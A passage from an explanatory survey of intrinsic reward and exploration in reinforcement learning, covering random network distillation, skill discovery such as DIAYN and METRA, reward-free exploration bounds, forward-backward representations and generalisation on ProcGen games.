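- a predictor that lacks the necessary information or is too simple;
- a training process that fails to find the best predictor.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of examples. Random network distillation removes errors due to chance, because the target isn't random once its weights are fixed, and errors due to an inadequate predictor, because the designer can choose one capable of matching the target. It does not remove errors from the training process.

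The experimenters set Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring an underground maze, to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never tell whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Random network distillation stops rewarding this once both rooms are familiar, because the reward doesn't depend on predicting which room comes next.

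By the same reasoning, an agent should lose interest in a TV with ten fixed pictures once it has seen them all often enough. Fresh static should hold its interest longer because every frame is a new image, and the reward would fade only if the predictor learned to copy the target on static in general. An endless series of new films could hold the agent's interest even longer. The method handles uncertainty about which image comes next, but not an unlimited supply of unfamiliar images.

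The agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these states still look novel to the agent because they are hard to reach safely and therefore rare in its experience. This behaviour is harmless in a game, but a real robot with the same bonus might repeatedly approach the edge of a staircase.

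### One hard game and the rest of Atari

Researchers often tuned their methods on Montezuma's Revenge and then tried them on a few similar games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first presented in 2020), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested how far success in that game carried over to others. They ran the same learning program, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning, on 60 Atari games with different bonuses: the curiosity module's reward, random network distillation and two "pseudo-counts", which estimate how often the agent has seen similar images. They compared these with an agent that explored only by occasionally acting at random.

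The bonuses helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where pseudo-counts and random network distillation reached nearly 5,000 points, far more than random exploration. In six other games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and random exploration was clearly better in Gravitar. Across the whole set of games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. After 50 million frames, for example, one of the pseudo-counts had scored 19,228 in Seaquest against 4,916 for random exploration, but only 4.6 against 62.2 in Robotank. Methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse elsewhere.

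Taïga and colleagues tested whether tuning explained the poor results by retuning two of the bonuses on five other games. Results outside those games changed little. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't solve the problem either. Among the hard games, it clearly helped only random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge.

The choice of learning program seems to have mattered more. The next table shows scores with and without random network distillation for Rainbow and for PPO, the program that Burda and colleagues used. The PPO agents trained for about two billion frames and the Rainbow scores are from 50 million, so scores are comparable only between agents that used the same program.

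| Game | PPO alone | PPO with bonus | Rainbow alone | Rainbow with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,148 | 991 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 553 | 2,790 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 128 | 320 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 2,273 | 2,347 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,460 | 1,435 |

PPO scored nothing in Venture without the bonus, but Rainbow did equally well with or without it. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may get some of the same benefit by replaying important events from its memory more often, so it learns more from a single lucky success.

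The comparison isn't entirely fair to random network distillation. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that it used only the bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to the original result. But this also supports the study's main point, since it means the bonus alone did not produce the original score.

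This study tests whether a reward formula that is useful in one environment is also useful in others. It doesn't test whether skills transfer, because the agents were scored on the same games they trained on. A program can compute these bonuses in any Atari game, but Taïga's results show that they don't always help.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, holds that complex environments require intrinsic motivation. Steven Byrnes doubts this. Agents with only extrinsic reward never found the goal in the maze, which supports Cannell's view. But the game Venture also seemed to require intrinsic motivation until a different learning program did well there without intrinsic reward.

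### When the bonus competes with the task

As Barto and Şimşek warned, adding a bonus to a task reward can make an agent do worse at the task. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reported an early example in Q\*bert, one of its 14 Atari games, where bonuses lowered the score. When the game's environment changed dramatically, the predictor could not adapt quickly, so the agent got nearly the same bonus in almost every state and the bonus no longer guided its exploration.

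The size of the problem depends on β, which here is the weight of the bonus, and on how long an episode lasts. Suppose the corridor robot gets 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and there is a TV near the entrance that gives it a squared error of 0.25 at every step. Ignoring discounting and any bonus on the way to the coin, watching the TV for a 20-step episode earns

20 × 0.25 × β = 5β.

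This is more than the coin is worth if β is above 0.2. In an episode of 2,100 steps, as in VizDoom, the TV earns 525β, so the coin is the better choice only if β is below about 0.002. A weight that works well in one environment could therefore fail in another simply because the episodes are longer.

Potential-based corrections aim to keep the guidance that a bonus provides without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

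F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the terms in between cancel, so if the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whichever route the agent took. The bonus then adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't make watching the TV better than fetching the coin. It can still help the agent early on by rewarding steps towards states with a high potential.

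Curiosity rewards don't fit this formula directly, because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as its current state. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) studied Generalized Reward Matching, a method that can work with any intrinsic reward and is meant to guarantee that the agent's best policy is still the best one for the task. The study compared it with three kinds of intrinsic motivation in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Intrinsic rewards raised the agents' early scores but also changed how they played. The method reduced reward hacking, but only in some scenarios.

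A guarantee about the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will learn it. In Metoyer's experiment, hardly any of the agents with a button learned to finish the task, although finishing was worth more than pressing it. Corrections of this kind remove the long-run incentive to prefer the bonus, but they can't prevent every distraction during training.

### Behaviours that appear and then vanish

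Another way to avoid the conflict is to let the agent practise with curiosity alone before giving it the task, as Barto and Şimşek suggested. This works only if the agent retains something useful from the practice. At DeepMind, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues examined this in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), using a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid. Each trained for 100,000 episodes and was rewarded only for errors in predicting the next state.

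The arm soon began pushing around the two cubes in front of it, then learned to push them up the sloping walls of their bin, which made them easier to lift. After about 25,000 episodes it could pick up a cube without using the slopes. Later it carried cubes out of the workspace, balanced them on their edges and corners, and moved both at once. The humanoid learned to stay upright, then to stumble, take larger steps, balance on one foot and sit down. Later in training it could also make quick turns and leap backwards.

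Nobody rewarded any of these behaviours, but the agent did not accumulate them. As the predictor improved, each behaviour stopped earning the agent's internal reward, and training overwrote it with the next. The corridor robot in the earlier example finished practice with five skills because it saved each one, whereas a robot trained like this arm might keep only the last.

Groth and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube with the arm, letting it use five of the saved copies as fixed skills. Copies from the first 10,000 episodes helped less, but copies from the next 20,000 sped up learning about as much as hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

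This experiment comes closer than the Mario tests to comparing curiosity with extrinsic reward, and the two performed about equally well. Curiosity still had a real advantage, because nobody had to design the intermediate rewards. But the experiment used the same arm and cubes throughout, so it tested transfer to a new reward, not to a new environment. It also covered only one task, and the learning curves left out the thousands of practice episodes that produced the saved skills.

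The researchers' choice of what the agent would observe, made before training began, was also important. Of the 72 numbers in its observations, 48 described the cubes. Because the agent was rewarded for errors in predicting its observations, it had a good reason to move the cubes, and the later task was to lift one. If the observations had described only the arm's joints, the same reward formula might have led the agent to wave the arm around without lifting anything.

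One run of 100,000 episodes yields 1,000 saved policies, and Groth and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose which to keep. The curiosity reward doesn't help with that choice, because it falls as a behaviour becomes predictable, whether or not a later task will need that behaviour.

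## 2018 to 2026: meeting a new reward in a familiar environment

Skill-discovery methods avoid the overwriting that affected DeepMind's simulated arm by giving the agent a fixed number of skills from the start and rewarding it for keeping them different. The agent first practises these skills without a task, then receives a task in the same environment. This is transfer to a new reward, which is the easier of the two kinds of transfer and has the better-developed theory.

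### Skills that a program can tell apart

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) described a method now known as DIAYN. One neural network performs all the skills, and a label z determines which one it performs.

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a label at random. With five skills, each label has a probability p(z) of 0.2. The policy receives the label along with every observation until the episode ends.
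2. A second network, the discriminator, examines each state the agent visits and guesses the label. The probability it gives to the correct label is q(z | s).
3. The agent's reward is r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).
4. The policy trains on this reward, while the discriminator trains to guess better.

If the discriminator can't tell the skills apart, q is 0.2 and the reward is 0. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. The maximum reward is ln 5, or about 1.6. The agent therefore gets the most reward in states that it doesn't visit when using its other skills. In the corridor, five skills might end up in five different rooms even though nobody set the rooms as goals.

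On average, this reward approximates the mutual information between states and labels,

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H is entropy. It measures how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike a reward for surprise, it doesn't fade as the second network improves. A better discriminator raises the reward for a distinctive skill, so the agent has a reason to keep performing it. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes the skills further apart.

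In "Diversity Is All You Need", Eysenbach and colleagues gave every skill an equal probability of being chosen throughout training. They found that an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, which adjusted these probabilities during training, soon chose only a handful of skills, so the agent stopped practising the rest.

With no task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then picked the skill that scored highest on each body's standard task and trained it further on that task's reward. On all three bodies they tested, the pretrained skill improved faster than a policy starting from random weights.

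The plot leaves out the practice steps, on the assumption that practice took negligible effort or that many tasks would reuse it. The first assumption makes sense when most of the effort goes into judging behaviour, for instance because a person has to do it. The second doesn't describe this comparison, which had one task per body.

Another experiment required the ant to visit five points in order. A controller that chose one of the learned skills every 100 steps did better than several methods without skills. It did better still when the discriminator was given only the ant's centre of mass, so that the skills had to differ in where they took the ant. That choice prepared the agent for navigation, even though the reward formula included no navigation task.

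### What it costs to be ready for any reward

DIAYN does not guarantee how many later tasks its skills will cover. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration would prepare an agent for any later task. Their agent first explores an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, without any reward. After it stops exploring, it must be able to compute, for any reward it is given, a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

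1. For each state and each time step, it rewards the agent for being in that state at that step, and saves the policies that result.
2. It runs saved policies at random and records what happens.
3. From the records, it estimates the probability of every transition.
4. When a reward arrives, it plans a policy using those estimates.

The first step resembles the corridor robot's practice, with every state as a goal. But this agent keeps a map for later tasks rather than a set of skills. The program can ignore states that the agent rarely reaches under any policy, because they barely affect the return.

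When the agent knows its one reward in advance, the number of episodes it needs grows as SAH²/ε². To be ready for every reward, it needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. Jin and colleagues' program needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε², leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. The S² factor is plausible because a full table of transitions has S²A entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and an unknown reward might depend on any of them.

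Later researchers reduced the power of H, but S remained squared. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) lists a bound of H³S²A/ε² from 2021. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues tightened the bound by changing the exploration bonus for the nth visit from the usual 1/√n to 1/n, so the hundredth visit earns 0.01 instead of 0.1.

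Maximum-entropy exploration, which trains a policy to visit the reachable states as evenly as possible, can also provide the coverage needed to learn later rewards. Jin and colleagues calculated that the guarantee for an existing method of this kind would require an amount of practice that grows as S⁵, where S is the number of states.

Few agents need to be ready for every reward, so Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered N unknown tasks. Their agent explores using only a bonus that shrinks each time it repeats an action in the same state. It then receives the rewards that its recorded steps would have earned in each task. It needs about log(N)H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the log N factor.

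The table compares the three approaches for an environment with 100 states. To show only the effect of S and N, it leaves out A, H, ε and all constants, and sets the other logarithm beside log N to 1.

| Number of later tasks | Learn each separately, 100N | Prepare for N tasks, 100(1 + ln N) | Prepare for any reward, 100² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 330 | 10,000 |
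| 100 | 10,000 | 561 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 791 | 10,000 |

For a single task, preparing for everything takes 100 times as much exploration as learning the task. At 100 tasks, it takes the same amount as learning each one separately. Preparing for N tasks takes less exploration than either approach once there are several tasks, and this would hold for any number of tasks a person could set. But preparing for everything also covers a harder case, in which somebody chooses each new reward after seeing how the agent did on the last.

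The omitted powers of H can matter a great deal. The best methods for a single known reward achieve H², and with 10 steps per episode, H⁵ is a thousand times larger. Zhang and colleagues make a fairer comparison with the reward-driven version of their own program, which also needs H⁵. Compared with that version, exploring without a reward requires almost nothing extra, even for one task.

These theorems support the first step of the argument for intrinsic reward. As Zhang and colleagues explain, an agent collecting data for one task may neglect parts of the environment that matter for other tasks. All the practice is included in the theorems' results, which are measured in exploration episodes. However, the theorems apply to environments small enough for a program to list every state, and the learner in the first column throws away its data after each task.

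### Three rooms and two skills

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses skill discovery by describing each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. With three states, each policy is a point in a triangle, and the points an agent can reach form a shape inside it. For any reward that depends only on the state, some corner of that shape is a best policy.

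Suppose a robot can follow three policies, or any mixture of them, in a building with three rooms. The third room has a slippery floor, and the robot can't spend more than 20% of its time there. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Maximising mutual information means choosing policies that are as far as possible from their own average. The measure of distance is the divergence

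D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. If the robot uses A and B equally often, the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). A and B are each 0.31 from this average, while C is only 0.04 from it. Including C would lower the mutual information, so the program learns A and B only. Giving it a hundred labels would produce a hundred copies of those two.

Now somebody rewards the robot for time in room 3. The best policy is C, which earns 0.2 per step, but each learned skill earns 0.1. The skills are therefore not optimal for every reward, although each is optimal for some reward.

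The shortage gets worse in larger environments. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, this kind of method finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states. An environment with S states and A actions can have as many as Aˢ corners. With 100 states and two actions, the method finds at most 100 skills, but there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰.

The average of the skills is a more useful starting point. Suppose we measure how hard a new task is to learn by the divergence between the robot's starting policy and the policy it needs. If the robot starts from the average of A and B, this divergence is at most 0.31. A robot trained only to stay in room 1 starts at A, so its divergence is 0 if the next reward is also for room 1, but 0.42 if it needs C and 1.46 if it needs B.

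Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the average is always the best start, in that it minimises the penalty under the worst reward anybody could choose. Of the results covered here, this comes closest to a proof that training without a task prepares an agent better than training on one. It doesn't apply when the later reward resembles the first, and the specialist may do better in that case. The proof also assumes that the learner can move from one set of shares to another in a single ideal step. A real agent has to find the policy changes that would produce that move, and Eysenbach and colleagues call their assumption somewhat unrealistic.

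### A shared test for eight intrinsic rewards

By 2021 researchers had developed many such methods, but had tested them with different learning programs on different tasks. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), tested eight of them, from three families, with the same procedure. Each agent practised without a task for up to 2 million steps, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task from its extrinsic reward. The benchmark used three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm, with four tasks for each. All eight methods used the same learning program and differed only in their intrinsic reward.

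- Knowledge-based methods reward an agent for what it can't yet predict. They include the curiosity module, random network distillation, and Disagreement, which trains five predictors and rewards the variance among them. Once all five have learned that a TV channel is random, they make similar predictions and the reward fades.
- Data-based methods carry out maximum-entropy exploration by rewarding states that are far from their nearest neighbours in a sample of other states.
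- Competence-based methods learn labelled skills, as DIAYN does.

Laskin and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of what the same learning program achieved after 2 million steps on the task's own reward. The best methods reached between 40% and 70%. When agents received exact positions and joint angles, those that started from random weights and trained for the same 100,000 steps were competitive with most of the methods. Practice was more useful when agents had to learn from images, perhaps because it also taught them how to interpret what they saw. The competence-based family did worst overall.

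Longer practice did not reliably help. The next table gives scores for random network distillation with exact positions. All agents had 100,000 steps of training on the task.

| Task | No practice | 100,000 steps of practice | 2 million steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walk | 229 | 229 | 826 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 236 | 383 | 590 |
| Walker, walk | 748 | 857 | 828 |
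| Arm, reach bottom right | 117 | 161 | 100 |
| Arm, reach top right | 94 | 168 | 140 |

The four-legged robot learned to walk much better after long practice, but the arm did worse after long practice than after short practice, and on one task it did slightly worse than with no practice. Laskin and colleagues plotted 18 curves, one for each combination of family, body and type of observation. In nine, the score stayed flat or fell as practice got longer. They thought this might be the biggest drawback of the methods. One possible cause is that an agent that practises for longer may have moved on to stranger behaviours, as DeepMind's arm did.

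DIAYN did especially badly with the arm. For reaching the top right, it scored 59 after short practice and 19 after long practice, while an agent with no practice scored 94. Laskin and colleagues suggest that DIAYN's 16 labels were too few. Episodes in the benchmark have a fixed length, so an agent can fall over and stay down, and the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the floor.

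They add that in OpenAI's Gym, the software used for the DIAYN experiments, episodes by contrast end when the simulated body falls. This indirectly rewards the agent for staying upright and so reveals part of the task, which weakens the claim that DIAYN discovered running and walking with no hint of what people wanted.

The low overall scores are now out of date. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal performance from images by agents that learn a model of their environment. It also notes that the environment hardly changes between practice and task, which makes the test easier for such agents.

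### What the practice steps could have bought

The benchmark compared agents that had taken up to 2.1 million steps with agents that had taken 100,000. Its score didn't count steps taken without a reward, because Laskin and colleagues assumed that such experience was unlimited.

If every step counts, practice is clearly a poor way to learn one task here. An agent trained on the task for 2 million steps scores 100% by definition, while the best methods in the original study reached at most about 70% after slightly more steps in total. With n tasks, the agents share the practice, and the same total would pay for

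100,000 + 2,000,000/n

steps of direct training on each. For the four tasks that share a body, this is 600,000 steps per task. For 20 tasks it is 200,000, and for 100 it is 120,000. The practised agents would need to beat fresh agents with those budgets, but the benchmark gave the fresh agents only 100,000. It therefore leaves open whether the practice was worthwhile for four tasks.

Counting only rewarded steps, as the benchmark does, is reasonable if rewards are hard to obtain and steps are easy to run. Both agents then use 100,000 rewarded steps per task, and any improvement from practice requires no extra rewarded steps.

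With either way of counting, the benchmark lacks an agent that spent the 2 million steps on the extrinsic reward for a different task. An agent trained to walk before it was trained to run, for example, would have had just as much experience with its body, and might have done better than the agents trained first on intrinsic reward. The benchmark can therefore test whether practice helps, but not whether intrinsic reward provides better practice than extrinsic reward.

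### Rewarding distance

The mutual information reward does not measure how different two skills are. With two skills, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, as soon as the discriminator can separate them perfectly, whether they differ by a hundred metres or only by a raised hand. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that this is why methods using this reward often learn simple, static poses. They also argue that a robot trained by pure exploration may keep finding new combinations of joint angles without ever going anywhere.

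METRA measures distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. A network φ gives each state a position on an abstract map, under the rule that states one step apart can be at most 1 apart on the map. The program draws a direction z for each episode, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Over an episode, the rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, because all the positions between the first and last cancel. If the direction z has length 1, an agent can earn up to 200 in 200 steps by making steady progress in that direction, but it earns nothing by standing still. Because the map has few dimensions, training has to use them for the differences that take longest to cross, such as those in the body's location, and leave out the exact position of each leg.

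The same rule should limit the appeal of a noisy TV. If any channel can follow any other, they are all one step apart, and the agent can't earn a total reward of more than about 1 by changing channels for a whole episode. But a light switch's two settings are also one step apart, so METRA would give the agent little reason to learn about the switch, even if a later task depended on it.

METRA was the first method without a task reward to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid directly from images. Park and colleagues also report that it did better on later tasks than previous methods of this kind. Comparing these methods with one another helps researchers choose an intrinsic reward, but not decide whether intrinsic reward is better than extrinsic.

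### Reusing old policies for a new reward

An agent can sometimes handle a new reward without learning a new skill. It only has to work out what its existing policies would earn. Successor features make this quick when the reward is a weighted sum,

r = φ · w,

where φ now stands for a list of features, such as parcels delivered and energy used, and w gives the weight of each feature in the current task. For each old policy, the agent stores ψ, the discounted total of each feature that it expects to collect. The policy's value under a new reward is then ψ · w.

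Suppose a delivery robot has a fast policy with ψ = (10, 8), meaning it delivers 10 parcels and uses 8 units of energy, and a slow policy with ψ = (6, 2). If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each unit of energy subtracts 0.2, the fast policy has a total reward of 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 and the slow one 5.6. If each unit of energy subtracts 1 instead, the totals are 2 and 4, so the robot should switch to the slow policy.

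The robot can also compare its policies again at every step and take the action with the highest value under any of them. This rule is called generalised policy improvement, and *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states its guarantee that the return is at least as high as the best old policy's. The return may be higher, because the robot can use different policies in different places. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combined this rule with successor features, and *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) reports that the combination produces good policies for unseen tasks almost instantly.

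This method counts against a strong version of the claim about intrinsic reward. In the usual setting, the agent sees the extrinsic rewards of a set of training tasks and learns its old policies from those tasks. The 2016 work includes a theorem that formalises the intuition that an agent should do well on a new task if it has met a similar one. Like the courier robot, such an agent learns transferable skills from extrinsic reward because it trains on several tasks.

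### A policy for every reward

With successor features, somebody still has to choose the features. If the tasks are to reach particular places, the agent needs a separate feature for every place. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed forward-backward representations, in which the program also learns the features.

They start from M, a table of how often a policy will visit each state in future, with later visits counted for less. Once M is known, the value of an action is simple to calculate. If going left leads to 3 discounted visits to room 1 and 1 to room 5, and the rewards there are 2 and −1, going left is worth 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. M doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent can learn M for a policy before there is a reward.

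Every policy has its own M, so Touati and Ollivier use two networks and a family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers z. The forward network F describes where an action will lead under policy z, and the backward network B describes how to reach each state. Training makes the product F · B match M as closely as possible. A new reward then requires only two calculations.

1. Multiply the reward in each recorded state by that state's B, and take the average. The result is z.
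2. In each state, take the action for which F · z is highest.

This works because the value of an action is M times the reward. Since M equals F · B, and B times the reward is z, that value is F · z. The policy therefore chooses the actions with the highest value under its own predictions, which makes it optimal for every reward if the networks are perfect.

An exact solution is guaranteed to exist only if the lists are as long as the number of states times the number of actions, or 400 numbers for 100 states and four actions. With shorter lists, the agent cannot tell some rewards apart, and it treats any reward unrelated to B as zero. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, an average prediction error of ε in the networks could lower the return by up to 300ε, according to the theory. Touati and Ollivier accept that a policy trained for one particular reward may do better on it.

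They also note that the method doesn't solve exploration, since it needs data from all over the environment. In their version, the agent explores by following policies for random values of z, which amounts to pursuing random rewards rather than surprise or novelty. This suggests that an agent may be ready for new rewards because it has practised with many different goals, and that curiosity is only one way to arrange such practice.

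*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested these methods on tasks from the benchmark. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no further training or planning once it has the reward. Forward-backward representations did best, reaching 85% of the performance of ordinary training on the task when the agents learned from a good collection of recorded experience. Successor features gave uneven results with several kinds of learned features, including those from the inverse model used for curiosity.

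The 85% figure excludes the practice steps taken to collect the data, because all the agents learned from existing recordings. Using recordings was a sensible way to separate learning from exploration, but it means the figure can't be compared directly with the benchmark's 40% to 70%, since the benchmark's agents had to collect their own experience.

More recent work questions how well one pair of networks can serve all rewards. The original method is circular, because F predicts the results of a policy that is defined by F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step version that learns to predict the results of the actions recorded in the data, then derives its policies from those predictions. This should be easier to train, but one step of improvement on recorded behaviour doesn't generally produce the best policy for a reward.

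### Humanoids that take a reward as an instruction

Researchers have since applied the approach to bodies that are much harder to control. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced Meta Motivo, which uses forward-backward representations to control a simulated humanoid. A user can specify a motion to follow, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, which the program converts into a value of z. The poses tested included a push-up and a handstand.

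*OMG* (2026), a paper on generating humanoid movement, groups Meta Motivo with BFM-Zero, a later program that also uses forward-backward representations. It says both can choose behaviours for several kinds of goal without retraining, but have mostly learned basic movements. Its own system works at a higher level, turning language, audio or human movements into motions for a robot to follow.

These programs show how much transfer to a new reward has improved since the playroom, but they are weaker evidence for intrinsic reward. Meta Motivo also learned from recordings of human movement, which steered it towards the ways people stand, walk and sit. A humanoid can move in an enormous number of ways, most of them useless twitches and falls, and the recordings helped determine which were worth practising. As with other zero-shot methods, its scores measure what it can do after pretraining and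 don't account for how much pretraining it needed.

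## 2021 to 2026: meeting an environment never seen in training

Meta Motivo's humanoid received new rewards in the same simulated world where it had practised. An unfamiliar world is a harder test. Curiosity had helped agents on new levels of Super Mario Bros, but those experiments included no agents trained to score points. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of agent on new levels. Of the studies covered here, it tests the claim most directly.

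### Games that generate their own levels

The test used ProcGen, a set of 16 video games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program builds each level from a number called the seed, so there are practically unlimited levels. The program varies the background and the position of objects, and in Maze it also varies the walls. Atari games lack this variety, and *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which describes a competition based on ProcGen, points out that agents can do well at them without generalising in any meaningful way.

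*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the usual procedure. In easy mode, an agent trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, then plays levels drawn from the game's full range. It gets no further training on the new levels and sees only a small colour image of the screen.

### A reward for spreading out

Zisselman and colleagues trained their exploring agents by maximum-entropy exploration. The quantity to maximise is the entropy of an agent's visits,

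H = −Σ d(s) ln d(s),

where d(s) is the share of an episode that the agent spends in state s. If the corridor robot spends a fifth of its time in each of five rooms, H is ln 5, or about 1.61. If it spends 80% of its time in one room and 5% in each of the others, H is about 0.78.

Because game images hardly ever repeat, the program estimates the spread from the distances between them. At each step the agent earns

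r = ln ‖s − s′‖,

where s is the current image, shrunk to 21 × 21 pixels, and s′ is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode. Suppose the corridor robot has been at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. If it moves on to 4, the second-closest earlier position is 2, and the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it turns back to 2, the closest earlier position is 2 itself and the next closest is one step away, so the reward is ln 1 = 0.

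The comparison starts over in every episode, so this reward, unlike the Mario agents' curiosity, doesn't fade during training. Memory is useful for earning it, because the best choice at a junction depends on which branches the agent has already tried. Zisselman and colleagues therefore gave their exploring agents a memory unit, a part of the network that carries information from one step to the next.

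### The gaps on 200 levels

They trained the explorers on this reward alone and trained other agents on each game's own points, using PPO for both. They measured the generalisation gap as a share of the training score:

gap = (training score − score on unseen levels) / training score.

The table gives their gaps after training on 200 levels. The last column is a separate calculation based on the same paper's final scores, which are averages of ten runs instead of four.

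| Game | Exploration reward | Extrinsic reward | Extrinsic reward, from ten-run scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% | 38% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% | 33% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% | 31% |

Across all 16 games, the explorers had the smaller gap in every one except Ninja.

The 1.7% gap for Maze is probably too low. When Zisselman and colleagues varied which neighbour the reward used, the setting they chose had a gap of 7.7%, averaged over three runs, and the other settings had gaps of 12.7% to 19.7%. Even the largest of these is only about half the gap for extrinsic reward, so the direction of the result looks solid, though its size in Maze is uncertain.

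### Why a route is easier to memorise than a search

Zisselman and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. Extrinsic reward is a strong signal that leads to one specific behaviour, which a network can memorise for each training level. Exploration is more varied, so it is harder to memorise.

Suppose a network learns to recognise each training maze from the pattern of its walls and remembers where the goal is. If the goal could be in any of 64 places (an invented number), remembering it would take very little storage: log₂ 64 = 6 bits per maze, or 1,200 bits for 200 mazes. An explorer would have to remember a path through the whole of each maze. It would be much easier to follow the wall on its right, and that rule works just as well in a maze it has never seen.

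Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and goal of each maze from an agent with a memory unit, so that it could see only its own position. The agent still solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, apparently by bumping into walls until it could tell which maze it was in. In new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. A popular approach to generalisation is to make an agent ignore details such as colour, but this agent memorised its training mazes without seeing any such details.

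Zisselman and colleagues also give a more formal argument, based on a general theorem about learning. The less information a policy contains about its training data, the tighter the limit on how badly it can generalise. A policy that only explores contains no information about where the rewards were, so it can't have memorised their locations. But this argument covers only the goal, and a new maze also has new walls. They leave open whether such policies are also less sensitive to changes in how an environment works.

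### What the two gaps compare

Each policy's gap between training levels and new levels is measured on its own objective. On new levels, the explorers lost little of their exploration score, while the other agents lost much of their points score. These scores have different units and different starting points, and a percentage loss can be misleading when part of a score takes no skill to earn.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a random policy would have no generalization gap. For this reason, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends reporting what random actions score on the same levels. In Heist, a game with keys to find, Keshari's trained agents completed about 29% of unseen levels, no better than random play, which completed about 32%.

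A similar adjustment makes extrinsic reward look worse in Maze. The usual baseline there is 5, a score an agent can reach without seeing the screen. The reward-trained agents scored 9.1 in training and 5.6 on new mazes, so they lost 3.5 of their 4.1 points above the baseline, or 85%.

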